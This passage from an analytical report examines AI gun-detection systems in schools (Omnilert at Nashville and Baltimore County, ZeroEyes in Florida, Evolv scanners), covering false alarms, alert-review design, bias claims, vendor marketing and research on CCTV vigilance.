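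The school board soon voted unanimously to put the scanners in every high school, at $1.25 million a year. During the pilot, 10% of students had needed a second search, and none of these searches found a threat, according to the Nashville Scene. At a school of 2,000, that rate would mean 200 second searches every morning. The district had called the pilot effective and said it was "helping detect weapons", in a news release quoted by Tennessee Firefly's *Metro Nashville Public Schools Board of Education to vote*. The pilot provided little evidence for that claim, since there may have been no weapons to find.

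By the time the board extended the scanners to middle schools later in 2025, they had led to the arrest of at least two students with loaded handguns in their bags, one of them at Antioch, according to NewsChannel 5's *Metro Nashville schools to install weapons detection systems in all middle schools*. Neither gun would have been visible to a camera. But scanners also miss weapons. In 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife through Evolv's scanners in his backpack and later attacked a classmate with it. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, cited the case when it accused Evolv of deceptive advertising, and a 2024 settlement barred the company from making unsupported claims.

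The district also kept Omnilert and added its software to more cameras, WPLN News reports. The company now recommends enabling gun detection on every eligible camera where feasible. Coverage depends partly on money, because Omnilert charges about $500 a year for each camera stream, with discounts for larger numbers, according to Education Week (2025). For a school with 100 cameras and the software on 25 of them, covering the rest would cost up to $37,500 more a year. If the added cameras produced false alerts at the same rate as the old ones, someone would also have to check about four times as many.

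Defending Omnilert, Fraser told CNN that the company always recommends using camera detection in a layered system, which may include people and metal detectors. This is sensible advice, though when the Nashville system went live he had stressed that the software covers a much larger area than metal detectors "just placed in school lobbies", as Omnilert reported at the time. Antioch already combined the cameras with visitor checkpoints, shatter-resistant window film and two police officers, but none of the layers was a routine way to find a pistol that a student had hidden.

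Calling camera detection a layer also leaves open how much it adds. Suppose an entrance scanner stops 80 of the 100 guns in the earlier example, and camera detection gives a useful alert for 18% of the 20 that get through. The cameras then help in three or four cases, compared with 18 if there were no scanner. They could help in more, because an intruder who forces his way past the scanner with a rifle in his hands is also the easiest for a camera to detect.

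Cameras can help find a hidden gun when someone has a reason to check the recording. At East High School, another Nashville school, an officer saw a student arrive with two backpacks, make eye contact with him and turn back towards the car park. The student returned with only one. The officer saw on surveillance video that the student had discarded the other bag near the cafeteria loading dock, and found a loaded handgun inside it, according to NewsChannel 5's *Nashville high school student arrested after loaded, stolen gun found outside school*.

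## Kenwood High School: a cancelled alert that still brought police

On the evening of 20 October 2025, armed police handcuffed and searched 16-year-old Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert's software had sent an alert for a gun, but Allen had been holding a packet of Doritos. The school district's reviewers recognised the false alarm within two minutes and cancelled the alert. But the principal had also received it, and eleven minutes after the cancellation she reported it to a police officer.

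Allen and three friends were waiting for a ride home from football practice. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools, except for the dispatch time, which IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* takes from the students' lawsuit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's system issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a county police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
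| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

At least six patrol cars came. According to the lawsuit, as described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn, and ordered all four to their knees before handcuffing and searching them. They found no weapon. *High school student surrounded by police and handcuffed* (Thubron) reports that police later found the packet in a nearby bin. Allen had finished the crisps about 20 minutes before the cars arrived, so the officers were acting on a picture of a packet he had thrown away at about the earliest time they could have heard of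 the alert.

### The inspector's findings

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints and reported in November 2025. Some complainants said the system was ineffective, and others claimed that it flagged disadvantaged students and students of colour more often than other students.

According to the inspector, Allen was holding something near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle. The Baltimore Banner reports that the inspector concluded the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand and had not identified the packet itself as a threat. Omnilert blamed the light on the packet and other problems with the image. Allen told a television station that he remembered "two hands and one finger out", a comment quoted in The Independent's *Cops swarm and handcuff a student*.

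These explanations are compatible, and in Cannes an outstretched arm could be enough to set off a gun alert. But a detector's score doesn't show what triggered it. To find out, somebody would have to edit the packet out of the frames, run the software again and see how far the score fell. If it barely fell, a student with a phone at his hip could set off the same alarm.

CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that Omnilert said the image closely resembled a gun and that the company "verified and forwarded" it to the district within seconds. The district's reviewers were therefore the second human check, and they rejected an alert that Omnilert's staff had let through.

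Fifteen people received it, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened the text message on her phone, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The inspector found that zooming in on the hand like this could cause a user to overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal said she noticed that message only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the grounds.

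The students' lawsuit alleges that she opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the reviewers had cancelled it, then took a screenshot and sent it to the resource officer. If that is right, the cancellation had probably reached her phone before she zoomed in, so the zooming explains little. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer, Lon Engel, goes further and says she overrode the cancellation. She could only have overridden it if she knew about it, and the district says she didn't.

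It is also unclear whether the principal had been trained. Investigators were told that principals and other administrators received in-person training before the system went live, but the inspector could not verify this because nobody supplied attendance logs. The district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and given no individual training. The inspector said this principal had received no Omnilert training, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article. When the district announced the system, alerts were supposed to go to professionals trained to identify guns, according to Center Maryland's *Baltimore County schools add gun detection software to 7,000 security cameras* (2023).

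### Everyone at once, or reviewers first

The district's reviewers did their job well, but the alert went out before they had reviewed it. According to the lawsuit, the district had configured the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's staff approved an alert, so the principal received it at the same time as the reviewers.

This arrangement is parallel review. Everyone gets the alert while the reviewers are still judging it, and a second message follows if they cancel it. In sequential review, only the reviewers get the alert at first, and other people are told only if the reviewers validate it. Omnilert describes a sequential process on its website, in which software detects a possible gun and a person verifies it before messages go to the police and the community. At Kenwood, the company did its own check first, but the district reviewed the alert while it was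 also going to everyone else.

The table compares the two arrangements at the district's stage, using the Kenwood figures and assuming that the three reviewers were among the fifteen recipients.

| | Everyone at once | Reviewers first |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wait before others learn of a real gun | None | One to two minutes |
| People who see a false alert that the reviewers cancel | 15 | 3 |
| Reviewers wrongly cancel an alert for a real gun | Twelve other people may still act | Nobody else knows of it |
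| Reviewers do not answer | Other people can act | The alert goes no further |

If somebody is crossing a car park with a rifle, a two-minute delay could use up all the warning time a school has. But the delay depends on how fast the reviewers work, and judging one picture need not take two minutes. ZeroEyes says its staff can do it in under a second. If reviewers usually answered within ten seconds, sequential review would usually add no more than ten seconds.

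The risk of parallel review depends mostly on how many messages it sends. Engel says the county's schools get 12 false positives a day. That is a lawyer's figure in a live dispute, but it fits the "thousands" of alerts the inspector counted since 2023. Across 9,500 cameras, it is a low rate of about one false alarm per camera every two years, but it adds up to 4,380 a year. If each one reached twelve people besides the reviewers, as at Kenwood, the district would send about 52,600 messages a year that nobody should act on. Even if people correctly ignored 99.99% of them, the rest would lead to about five needless calls to the police every year. Reducing that to one call every two years would require people to be right about 99.999% of the time, which is more than training can be expected to achieve. Cutting the recipients from twelve to two would prevent more of these calls than halving the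 error rate of all twelve.

Central reviewers also get far more practice than principals. With 12 alerts a day across, say, 100 schools, a principal would see one about every eight days, while the central office would see them all and learn what the usual false alarms look like. A principal who rarely gets a message about a possible gun, and is responsible for the students in the picture, will find it hard to ignore.

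The main argument for telling everyone is that reviewers can be wrong too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one real gun a year appears in the district's alerts and that reviewers wrongly cancel one real alert in twenty. Parallel review would then give the district a second chance to catch a real gun once in 20 years. Over the same period it would produce about 100 needless police calls at the 99.99% rate, or ten if mistakes happen only once every two years. To stop a shooting, a principal would have to recognise a gun that three trained people had dismissed, and the police would have to arrive in time. Neither seems likely enough to justify the needless calls, though some parents would accept ten frightening mistakes to stop one shooting.

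A district has options between these extremes. It could send alerts to the reviewers first and release them to everyone else automatically if nobody answers within 30 seconds, in case a reviewer is asleep or in a meeting. It could send an early warning to staff in the building but not to police. It could also replace the alert with the cancellation, so that anyone opening the old link sees "cancelled" across the picture. With text messages, the cancellation arrives separately and the original stays on the phone. The inspector recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone would see alerts in the same format, and that the district reconsider how many people receive them.

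Any of these changes might have been enough at Kenwood, because the reviewers had finished eleven minutes before the principal made her report. A phone call from the precinct to the district's safety office would also have settled the matter, and talking to the sergeant who had helped cancel the alert might have done the same.

Instead, the report became more alarming as people passed it on. The principal reportedly told the resource officer that the object might not be a weapon, but the officers who came to the school were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Neither the principal's doubt nor the cancellation seems to have been passed on to them in the phone calls. The cancellation was sent to fifteen phones, which would not reach an officer who heard about the gun by radio. The inspector warned that the district loses control of the notifications once the police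 are involved, according to WMAR-2 News.

The picture could have helped, since none of the district's three reviewers saw a gun in it. The lawsuit alleges that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it properly before drawing their weapons. Len Kamdang, a lawyer for the students, says all the officers had photographs of the boy with the packet, and that people had "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment" (Kelleher, in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*). That criticism fits the officers' alleged conduct better than the principal's. She had a picture from the software but, by her own account, no sign that anyone had reviewed it.

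### "Operated as designed"

Omnilert said in 2025 that its system had "operated as designed". Myriam Rogers, then the district's superintendent, also defended it, saying the program was supposed to alert people so that they could take a look. Both were right about the software and the reviewers, but the design also included the list of fifteen recipients, and because of that list, a cancelled alert reached someone who could call the police.

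Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it sends people anything that could be a firearm because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". It says on its website that eliminating false positives is an unrealistic goal for such a system. Setting the confidence threshold low enough to catch every possible gun is sensible, provided that false alarms go no further than a reviewer, who can dismiss one in a few seconds. The false alarm at Kenwood ended with a boy in handcuffs. He later went into therapy and, according to his grandfather, avoids the benches where police found him.

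The priority given to avoiding misses also does little to explain this alert. A low threshold lets in doubtful detections, but the lawsuit says that the Kenwood alert had a confidence rating of 90%. If so, the system gave a crisp packet a score high enough to pass nearly any threshold a school might choose, and a customer who cared much more about false alarms would have received the alert too. Giving priority to avoiding misses also does not prevent all of them, as the same company's miss at Antioch nine months earlier had shown.

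In its marketing, however, Omnilert said the system "distinguishes guns from inert objects", such as mobile phones and hand tools, to reduce false positives, according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because a system can make that distinction most of the time and still send every doubtful object to a reviewer. But a school board that had heard only the marketing claim might not expect a dozen false alarms a day.

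The company also uses the term "false positive" in an unusual way on its website. It says that when a vendor handles everything, a false positive typically means that somebody incorrectly validated a threat and started an emergency response. When the customer reviews the alerts, a false positive may result from human interpretation or procedure and not from the detection technology alone. Under the first definition, the thousands of alerts that reviewers cancelled would not count. By the usual definition, the software raised a false alarm at Kenwood at 7:04, before anyone in the district had seen the alert, although responsibility for the incident lies largely with what people did after 7:06.

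The students' lawsuit overstates a figure in the other direction. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit cites the inspector as finding that more than 99% of the alerts in Baltimore County schools were false positives that needed no police response. The inspector's figure covers only how many alerts required a call to the police, and some of the others may have shown real guns or good imitations. Omnilert's own list of harmless cases includes police officers, starting pistols at athletics practice and cadet drills.

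By November 2026 Omnilert had also apologised to the students for what happened and said that a cancelled alert "must stay canceled". That would be risky as an absolute rule, because someone in the school may know things that reviewers across the county do not. After Kenwood, the district instructed administrators who have doubts to contact the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. This seems better, but it only works if someone answers the phone, and the principal said that she had tried to reach safety staff.

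Julian Jones, the county councilman who had demanded a review, later praised the district and the police for their response. Jones, a former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that when something goes very badly wrong, "you have multiple failure points". In a joint statement with the district and the police, he said they had shown him examples of the system helping to prevent bad outcomes. The statement doesn't describe any of these examples, so readers cannot weigh them against the Kenwood case.

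### The claim of racial bias

Allen and his three friends are Black. His grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that race played a part. He claims that the software is more likely to raise a false alarm for a Black person, and that the principal might not have called the police about white students. When asked whether the same failures of communication would have happened if the boys had been white, Engel answered "Probably not".

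The inspector found no bias in the software, reasoning that it ignores a person's race and gender and responds only to a moving object. This is evidence that nobody built race into the system as an input. It is weak evidence that the system makes mistakes equally often for all groups, because a detector can do worse with one group even without any information about race.

This could happen in at least two ways, though nobody has shown that either happened here. It is already dark in Baltimore at 7:04 p.m. in late October, and a camera in poor light may record less contrast between a dark hand and a dark object than between a pale hand and the same object. The outlines of the hand and the object could then merge. Also, if Black people appeared more often in the training pictures with guns than in those without, the network could have learned skin colour as an accidental cue, just as the Granada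 detector learned white backgrounds.

The district could check for racial bias, because it has logged thousands of alerts. Suppose Black students accounted for half of the total time students spent in view of the cameras. Out of 1,000 false alarms about students, an unbiased detector would flag Black students in roughly 470 to 530. A count of 600 would be unlikely to be due to chance, but the district would still need to rule out other causes, such as older cameras at some schools. A staged test would make those causes easier to rule out. People with different skin tones would hold the same phone, umbrella and crisp packet in the same way, in daylight and after dark, while the software ran.

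A single false alarm cannot prove Davis's claim about the software, and the inspector's argument does not disprove it. A finding about the software would have no bearing on Davis's claim about the principal, and it would not cover what the police did. The lawsuit says one officer told the boys, "Hey, thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem." Even if the software made equal numbers of mistakes about Black and white students, the mistakes could be more dangerous for students whom police are quicker to treat as a threat.

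### Retraining, Parkville and the lawsuit

About a week after the incident, the district announced retraining. At that point it had agreed with Jones to hold one session a year. The inspector recommended two a year, for both school executives and the police, and the district said it would adopt the recommendations. Staff had a safety update meeting on 5 November, and the district says all administrators and its police partners went through retraining that month.

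Two days after the meeting, on 7 November, county police went to Parkville High School, in the same district, after an Omnilert alert. Staff moved students to a supervised area while officers searched the building, according to the AI Incident Database. The officers found no weapon, and normal activities resumed. WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* does not say whether the district's reviewers had validated the alert. If they had, the reviewers who caught the false alarm at Kenwood missed this one, and sequential review would not have prevented the search. If they had not, somebody had bypassed them for the second time in three weeks, and retraining principals would help only in that case.

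The four students sued in Baltimore County Circuit Court on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the board of education, the principal and several police officers. The students also sued Eric Knox, the district's executive director of school safety, although he was one of the three people who cancelled the alert. They allege unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. No court has ruled on these claims. The district and the police declined to comment, and Omnilert said it would respond in court.

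The complaint also quotes messages sent after the search. The resource officer allegedly told the principal that it had been a "bag of chips not a gun", with a laughing emoji, and she replied "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking". The messages may matter to a jury deciding how seriously the school took the risk of sending armed police to four teenagers, but they don't show why the principal reported the alert.

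Omnilert now faces lawsuits over a gun its system missed and over a false detection, but neither dispute is mainly about the confidence threshold. The Baltimore County students want damages and an order barring the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols. They also want rules to stop false alerts from bringing armed police. Under such an order, the district could resume using the same detector, with the same rate of false alarms, once it had changed who receives the alerts and what those people may do.

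## ZeroEyes: remote reviewers and a clarinet

At Kenwood, fifteen people received the alert while reviewers were still judging it. When ZeroEyes' software flags a possible gun, the picture instead goes first to the company's own analysts in an operations centre outside Philadelphia. The client and the police receive an alert only if an analyst accepts it.

ZeroEyes (2026) says the analyst has to judge whether the object is a real firearm, how the person holding it is behaving, and who nearby could be hurt. If other cameras cover the same place, the analyst checks those too. The company says verification takes three to five seconds at best. The analyst then calls 911, while the client's security staff get the same alert.

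The analysts see no live video, and their screens stay "absolutely blank" until the software flags something, a company spokesperson told Undark. This is good for privacy, since nobody in Pennsylvania can idly watch a school's corridors, but it also means that nobody at ZeroEyes is watching for guns the software misses. The company could hardly have people check everything, because the software analyses over three billion images a day, according to Intel's *Automated Optical AI Firearm Detection*. A person looking at one image a second would need 95 years to get through one day's images.

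The main benefit is that the client's staff no longer have to dismiss false alarms from umbrellas and drills. In SecurityInformed's *ZeroEyes*, Bryan Carper, the security director of a ZeroEyes customer, says a neighbouring district with a different system got so many false positives that staff ended up ignoring the alarms. The remark is company publicity, but it fits what happened at Willesden Green.

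Some clients hear about detections that fall short of a confirmed gun. Cornerstone Christian Academy, a private school in Las Vegas, had no real activation after installing the system. But a member of its security team told KTNV, a local television station, that the school gets a notification even when something is "somewhat suspicious".

Remote reviewers can't catch a gun that stays hidden, that the detector fails to recognise, or that appears only on cameras without the software. In 2024, Berkshire Schools in Ohio had ZeroEyes on about a third of its cameras, and the company charged $20 to $50 a month for each camera stream, according to WYSU's *Can AI make Northeast Ohio schools safer from gun violence?* (2024). Berkshire regularly runs simulations with the police and the company, which can reveal guns that the detector misses or an analyst wrongly dismisses.

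### The clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School

On 9 December 2025 the software flagged a student who was carrying a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. An analyst accepted the alert and the school went into lockdown.

The picture was more alarming than readers of the headlines might have thought. The boy wore camouflage and a tactical vest, and held the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to the police report quoted in WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025). He had dressed as a military character from the film *Red One* for a Christmas dress-up day. Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, said that in the image the boy appeared to be aiming at a door and looked like "a shooter about to do something bad", according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). The boy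 told police he did not know he had been holding the clarinet that way.

Police arrived within minutes. An officer searched classrooms but found no gunman and heard no commotion. Dispatchers then told him that, on a closer look, the rifle might be a band instrument. He found the boy in the band room, where students were hiding. Police took no further action. The correction reached this officer only after he had started searching, but at Kenwood the cancellation apparently never reached the officers.

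Somebody had recognised the instrument on a second look. The Washington Post reports that they were looking at the image ZeroEyes had flagged, while WKMG News 6 refers to the school's security cameras. If it was the flagged image, the analyst already had enough to identify the clarinet, and a longer look might have prevented the lockdown. If it was other footage, the analyst needed another camera angle or the next few seconds of video. Waiting five seconds to see whether the boy lowered the clarinet would have done no harm that day, but it could have led to deaths if he had been about to shoot. ZeroEyes does not seem to have disclosed how long the analyst took.

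The company and the school district both defended the decision. "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," Alaimo said. The superintendent told a parent, Kylee Ciullo, that the safety system had worked as intended. Ciullo agreed and complained only that the district had not told families about the costume.

The principal, Melissa Laudani, asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school, which seems a little unfair to a boy who said he hadn't been pretending. She told them an automated system had detected the threat, but didn't mention that a person had approved the alert.

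### Passing on doubtful pictures

Was the alert an error? It was a false positive, but Alaimo was defending the decision to send police on the strength of that picture, and that depends on how likely a gun seemed and how bad each kind of mistake would be. A reviewer who wants to minimise expected harm should pass the alert on when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the gun is real, *H* is the harm from ignoring a real gun and *C* is the harm from a needless police response. Rearranged, the rule is to pass the alert on when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*). If ignoring a real gun is 99 times as bad as a needless response, the cut-off is 1%, and the reviewer should pass the alert on even if the picture is 98% likely to be harmless.

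Suppose analysts see 100 doubtful pictures in a year, five of which show real guns. If they send all 100 to clients, they miss no guns but raise 95 false alarms. If they send none, they raise no false alarms but miss all five guns. Analysts with the same eyesight could produce either result, depending on their instructions.

ZeroEyes leans towards passing doubtful alerts on. Alaimo says that superintendents and police chiefs want the alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt". Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union expects reviewers to behave in much the same way, but considers this a weakness. He says that a reviewer who receives a computer alert for a gun, when seconds may be critical, will "err on the side of saying it's a weapon".

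The policy is defensible, but *C* is not small. It includes frightened children hiding in a band room, and armed police arriving in the belief that somebody is about to shoot. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network also warns of "alarm fatigue". ZeroEyes may not weigh these harms as a school would, because a missed shooting could ruin the company, while a needless lockdown would mostly embarrass it. Its analysts therefore have reason to send alerts that a school might not want.

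A policy of passing on doubtful pictures also contradicts the company's advertising. ZeroEyes claims on one version of its website that human verification "ensures zero false positives", but on another only that it "minimizes" them. In a brochure filed with Iowa's legislature, ZeroEyes promises that humans verify detections "to ensure no false alerts". A company employee quoted in Vision Systems Design's *PA Transit Authority to Deploy AI Gun Detection System* said that "zero false alarms ever reach the end customer". But the clarinet false alarm reached a customer, and so did an earlier one. In 2023 a high school in Clute, Texas, locked down after ZeroEyes wrongly reported a person with a rifle, according to The Washington Post.

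### Four thousand alerts

JT Wilkins, an executive vice president of ZeroEyes, told KTNV that the company had sent clients about 4,000 alerts since the start of the calendar year. More than 160 of them, or about 4%, had led police to apprehend somebody, though not necessarily to arrest them. That percentage doesn't measure the system's accuracy, either as precision or as recall.

Precision depends on whether a gun was present, regardless of what the police did next. An alert may be correct without leading to an apprehension if the gun is an officer's drawn pistol or a lawful carrier's rifle, or if the man carrying it has left by the time police arrive. Police may also apprehend someone whose gun turns out to be a toy. In the Kenwood case, four boys were handcuffed over a packet of crisps. If ZeroEyes had supplied that alert, it might have counted the handcuffing as an apprehension.

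It isn't clear that all 4,000 alerts were about guns, either. Police Magazine's *ZeroEyes Expands from AI Gun Detection to Knife Detection & Suspect Tracking* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the company also offered detection of knives, intruders, crowds and abandoned objects. That same month ZeroEyes (2026) launched "Public Safety Alerts". Its analysts check these too, but they come from outside data feeds rather than the client's cameras. One person walking past several cameras may also produce several alerts.

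Calculating recall requires knowing how many real guns produced no alert, and neither of Wilkins's figures includes them. An example with two invented companies shows how little we can learn about recall from the 4%.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts sent to clients | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Apprehensions | 160 | 160 |
| Alerts that showed a real gun | 3,800 | 200 |
| Real guns in view of enabled cameras | 38,000 | 210 |
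| Precision | 95% | 5% |
| Recall | 10% | 95% |

This assumes one alert for each gun. Company A mostly reports guards and police officers and misses nine guns in ten. Company B catches nearly every gun but sends 19 false alarms for each one. What Wilkins told a television station could be true of either company.

The company's other figures are no easier to interpret. In the schools edition of *Guns In Plain Sight* (2025), ZeroEyes counts 567 "true positive visible firearms" in 2023, 1,290 in 2024 and 2,273 in 2025 up to July, a total of 4,130. Yet in January 2026 ZeroEyes (2026) announced that it had passed 1,000 verified alerts of confirmed guns since 2023, a number the first count had already passed in 2024. The two figures probably count different things. The larger one might count the same gun once for each camera that filmed it, or include guns that analysts recognised as real but did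 not report because a police officer was carrying them.

Toy guns may account for some of the difference. In *Guns In Plain Sight* the company says its software filters out toys and replicas, but also that a realistic imitation can be a critical threat and that schools "can't afford to guess". Its spokesperson gave Undark a total of more than 1,000 "fake and real guns". It makes sense to report a convincing replica, because police could shoot the person holding it. But a school board that reads "true positive visible firearms" will not expect the total to include toys.

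The totals aren't specific to schools either, because ZeroEyes printed the same ones in its edition for businesses. Yet ZeroEyes presents them in the schools edition as evidence that guns are appearing more often on campuses. The 128% rise from 2023 to 2024 may largely reflect new customers, since more cameras will find more guns even if no more people carry them.

In the same publication, ZeroEyes says it processed about 124,000 images a day. That is a tiny fraction of the three billion reported by Intel, so it may be the number of images the software flagged for a person to check. At four seconds each, checking them would take 138 hours a day, or about six analysts working around the clock, which is plausible for a company of this size. The count for 2025 works out to roughly 11 or 12 visible firearms a day, so about one flagged image in 10,000 would have shown a gun, and the analysts would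 have dismissed nearly everything they saw. This estimate rests on a guess that "processed" means "flagged for review". ZeroEyes could settle the question by publishing the number of images its analysts check.

A school or transport operator deciding whether to buy such a system would need these figures:

| Figure | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Pictures flagged per camera-day, and the share analysts dismiss | The software's false-alarm rate and the analysts' workload |
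| Alerts sent to clients, divided into real guns, imitations and other objects | Precision after review |
| Real guns carried by police, guards or lawful owners | How many correct alerts need no response |
| Guns shown to enabled cameras in staged tests, and how many the software flagged | Recall |
| Flagged guns in those tests that analysts dismissed | Misses caused by review |
| Typical and slowest times from a gun's appearance to the client's alert | Whether a warning would come in time |

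ZeroEyes could supply some of this from its own records. The company says in its *FAQs* that it stores the image from every detection, true or false, and can provide reports on false positives. But its answer to the FAQ about how many false positives and false negatives the system produces gives no number. The company also claims that the software can detect any gun a human eye can identify. The Granada detector found only 46% of the pistols a person could recognise in its test clips. ZeroEyes may do far better than an academic detector from 2017, but only a test on comparable footage could show this.

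Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that Seminole County's school district, which includes Lawton Chiles, pays $250,000 for its ZeroEyes subscription. District officials declined to say whether the system had ever stopped a real threat.

### Real guns found by cameras

The system does appear to find real guns, though most of the published cases come from the company and lack the details needed to check them. ZeroEyes reports that it flagged a firearm in a subway station and that police apprehended the person carrying it. ZeroEyes' *Real World Gun Detection. Real World Results* describes a case in which armed people were outdoors late at night, an officer arrived within minutes of the alert, and police recovered several guns and apprehended several people. Camera detection should do well in a case like this, because the guns were in the open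 and nobody had started shooting.

*Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026), a less detailed trade press report, mentions a district where an AI detection system identified six real firearms. That is an impressive number for one district if pupils or visitors had brought the guns in, but if police officers were carrying them, it shows only that the detector works.

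ZeroEyes also says that in most cases staff did not know about the weapon until they received the alert. If so, the alerts gave people information they would otherwise have lacked, which the system at Antioch could not have done once the shooting began. But the company goes too far when it concludes from these detections that "potential incidents were successfully thwarted". Many people who carry a gun past a camera have no plan to fire it, so showing that an alert prevented a shooting would require evidence of what the person intended.

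### Evolv and the Federal Trade Commission

Outside scrutiny of weapon-detection claims has so far focused on Evolv, whose scanners Nashville installed after the Antioch shooting. Because these are entrance scanners, not camera software, their error rates are of little use in judging ZeroEyes, but the case shows that a supplier's advertising can go well beyond its evidence.

A member of the French evaluation committee wrote a note on misleading practices in the American market, which the committee annexed to its report. She describes an official evaluation of Evolv's scanners with convincing results, which later incidents and tests called into question, in particular because the scanners missed knives. She also estimates 85% "false negatives" for a trial in the New York subway, but she probably meant false positives. She says the errors slowed passengers down, which a missed weapon would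 not do, and StateScoop reports that the Legal Aid Society called the trial "objectively a failure" because of its high false positive rate.

In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of deceptively advertising that its scanners would detect all weapons. The FTC also said the company misled customers by claiming that artificial intelligence made the scanners more accurate and cost-effective than metal detectors. Evolv insisted that its product was a weapons detector, not a metal detector. The complaint, as quoted by the EFF, a digital rights group, calls this "solely a marketing distinction" because the scanners detect only metal.

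The complaint also shows that reducing misses can increase false alarms. After the scanners missed the knife in Utica, school officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, StateScoop reports. The district eventually replaced its Evolv scanners with ordinary metal detectors, according to Undark.

Evolv settled with the FTC without a trial, though the French note describes the outcome as a condemnation of the company. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about detecting weapons, reducing false alarms or outperforming metal detectors. Some schools could also cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*. PYMNTS's *FTC* quotes Evolv as saying it was pleased that the commission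 "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". That is a fair description of a case about advertising, but the settlement isn't evidence that the scanners work. Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reports that schools largely kept them.

The order binds only Evolv, but Samuel Levine, who then led the commission's consumer protection bureau, said more generally that claims about technology "need to be backed up", especially when they involve children's safety. ZeroEyes would struggle to back up "zero false positives" after the clarinet incident. To support a claim about missed guns, the company would have to publish the results of staged tests like those at Berkshire Schools, including the guns that never reached an analyst's screen.

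## Experiments on people watching CCTV

When the software misses a gun, a person watching the screens can spot it only if they are looking at the right picture at the right moment, are still paying attention, and recognise the gun. Psychologists have studied these abilities since the 1940s, but rarely with guns or in real control rooms.

### Mackworth's clock

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, wanted to know why wartime radar operators missed more echoes as a shift went on. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes his simple substitute for the radar screen, a blank dial with a pointer that moved round it in small steps, one a second. People watched it for two hours. The pointer jumped twice the usual distance about 12 times every half-hour, and the watcher had to press a key each time. People missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour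 and between 26% and 28% in each half-hour after that.

Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. Most of it came early, and people were still catching nearly three-quarters of the jumps at the end of two hours.

There are two main explanations for why watchers' attention lapses. Grier et al. (2003) favour depletion, in which watching uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the watcher can renew it. They point out that vigilance tasks impose a heavy mental workload and can be very stressful, which would be odd if watchers were merely drowsy. The other explanation, underload, is that the job gives people too little to do, so their minds wander while they keep looking at the screen.

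The two explanations predict different results when the job changes:

| Change | Depletion | Underload |
|---|---|---|
| The picture gets harder to see | Faster decline | Slower decline, since the work demands more |
| The watcher breaks off to do another demanding task | Little recovery | Good recovery |
| Software takes over part of the search | The watcher stays alert for longer | The watcher drifts sooner |

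The last row matters most for camera alerts but has the least direct evidence. On the first row, Parasuraman and colleagues ran an experiment using video of people reaching for or using either a gun or a hairdryer. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014) reports that detection of the gun fell over time when the picture was degraded but not when it was clear. That favours depletion, although a gun in a clear picture may be so easy to see that even a tired watcher finds it.

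In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) interrupted people who were watching for visual signals and gave some a complete rest and others a different vigilance task, with letters and numbers. The complete rest helped most. If boredom were the whole problem, a change of task should have helped about as much.

Underload probably still plays a part. *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance* describes 42 operators and 31 novices who watched 90 minutes of security footage from a heavy-industry site. They alternated between engagement and disengagement, and managed this in different ways. Some of the lapses may have been a way to rest without taking a break, which would fit both explanations. Whatever the cause, operators would miss a gun that appeared during a lapse.

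### Half the targets

Surveillance video is much harder to monitor than Mackworth's clock, where the target was always the same double jump. A man seen putting something in his pocket may be stealing or putting away his gloves. *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* (Donald, Donald and Thatcher, 2015) compared novices, generalist operators and specialists on a task of this kind. Across the three groups, participants detected 50% of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms.

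The watchers often missed targets and often raised false alarms, which suggests that they had trouble telling a target from ordinary behaviour. Excessive caution does not explain their poor hit rate, because people who report only what they are sure of should raise few false alarms.

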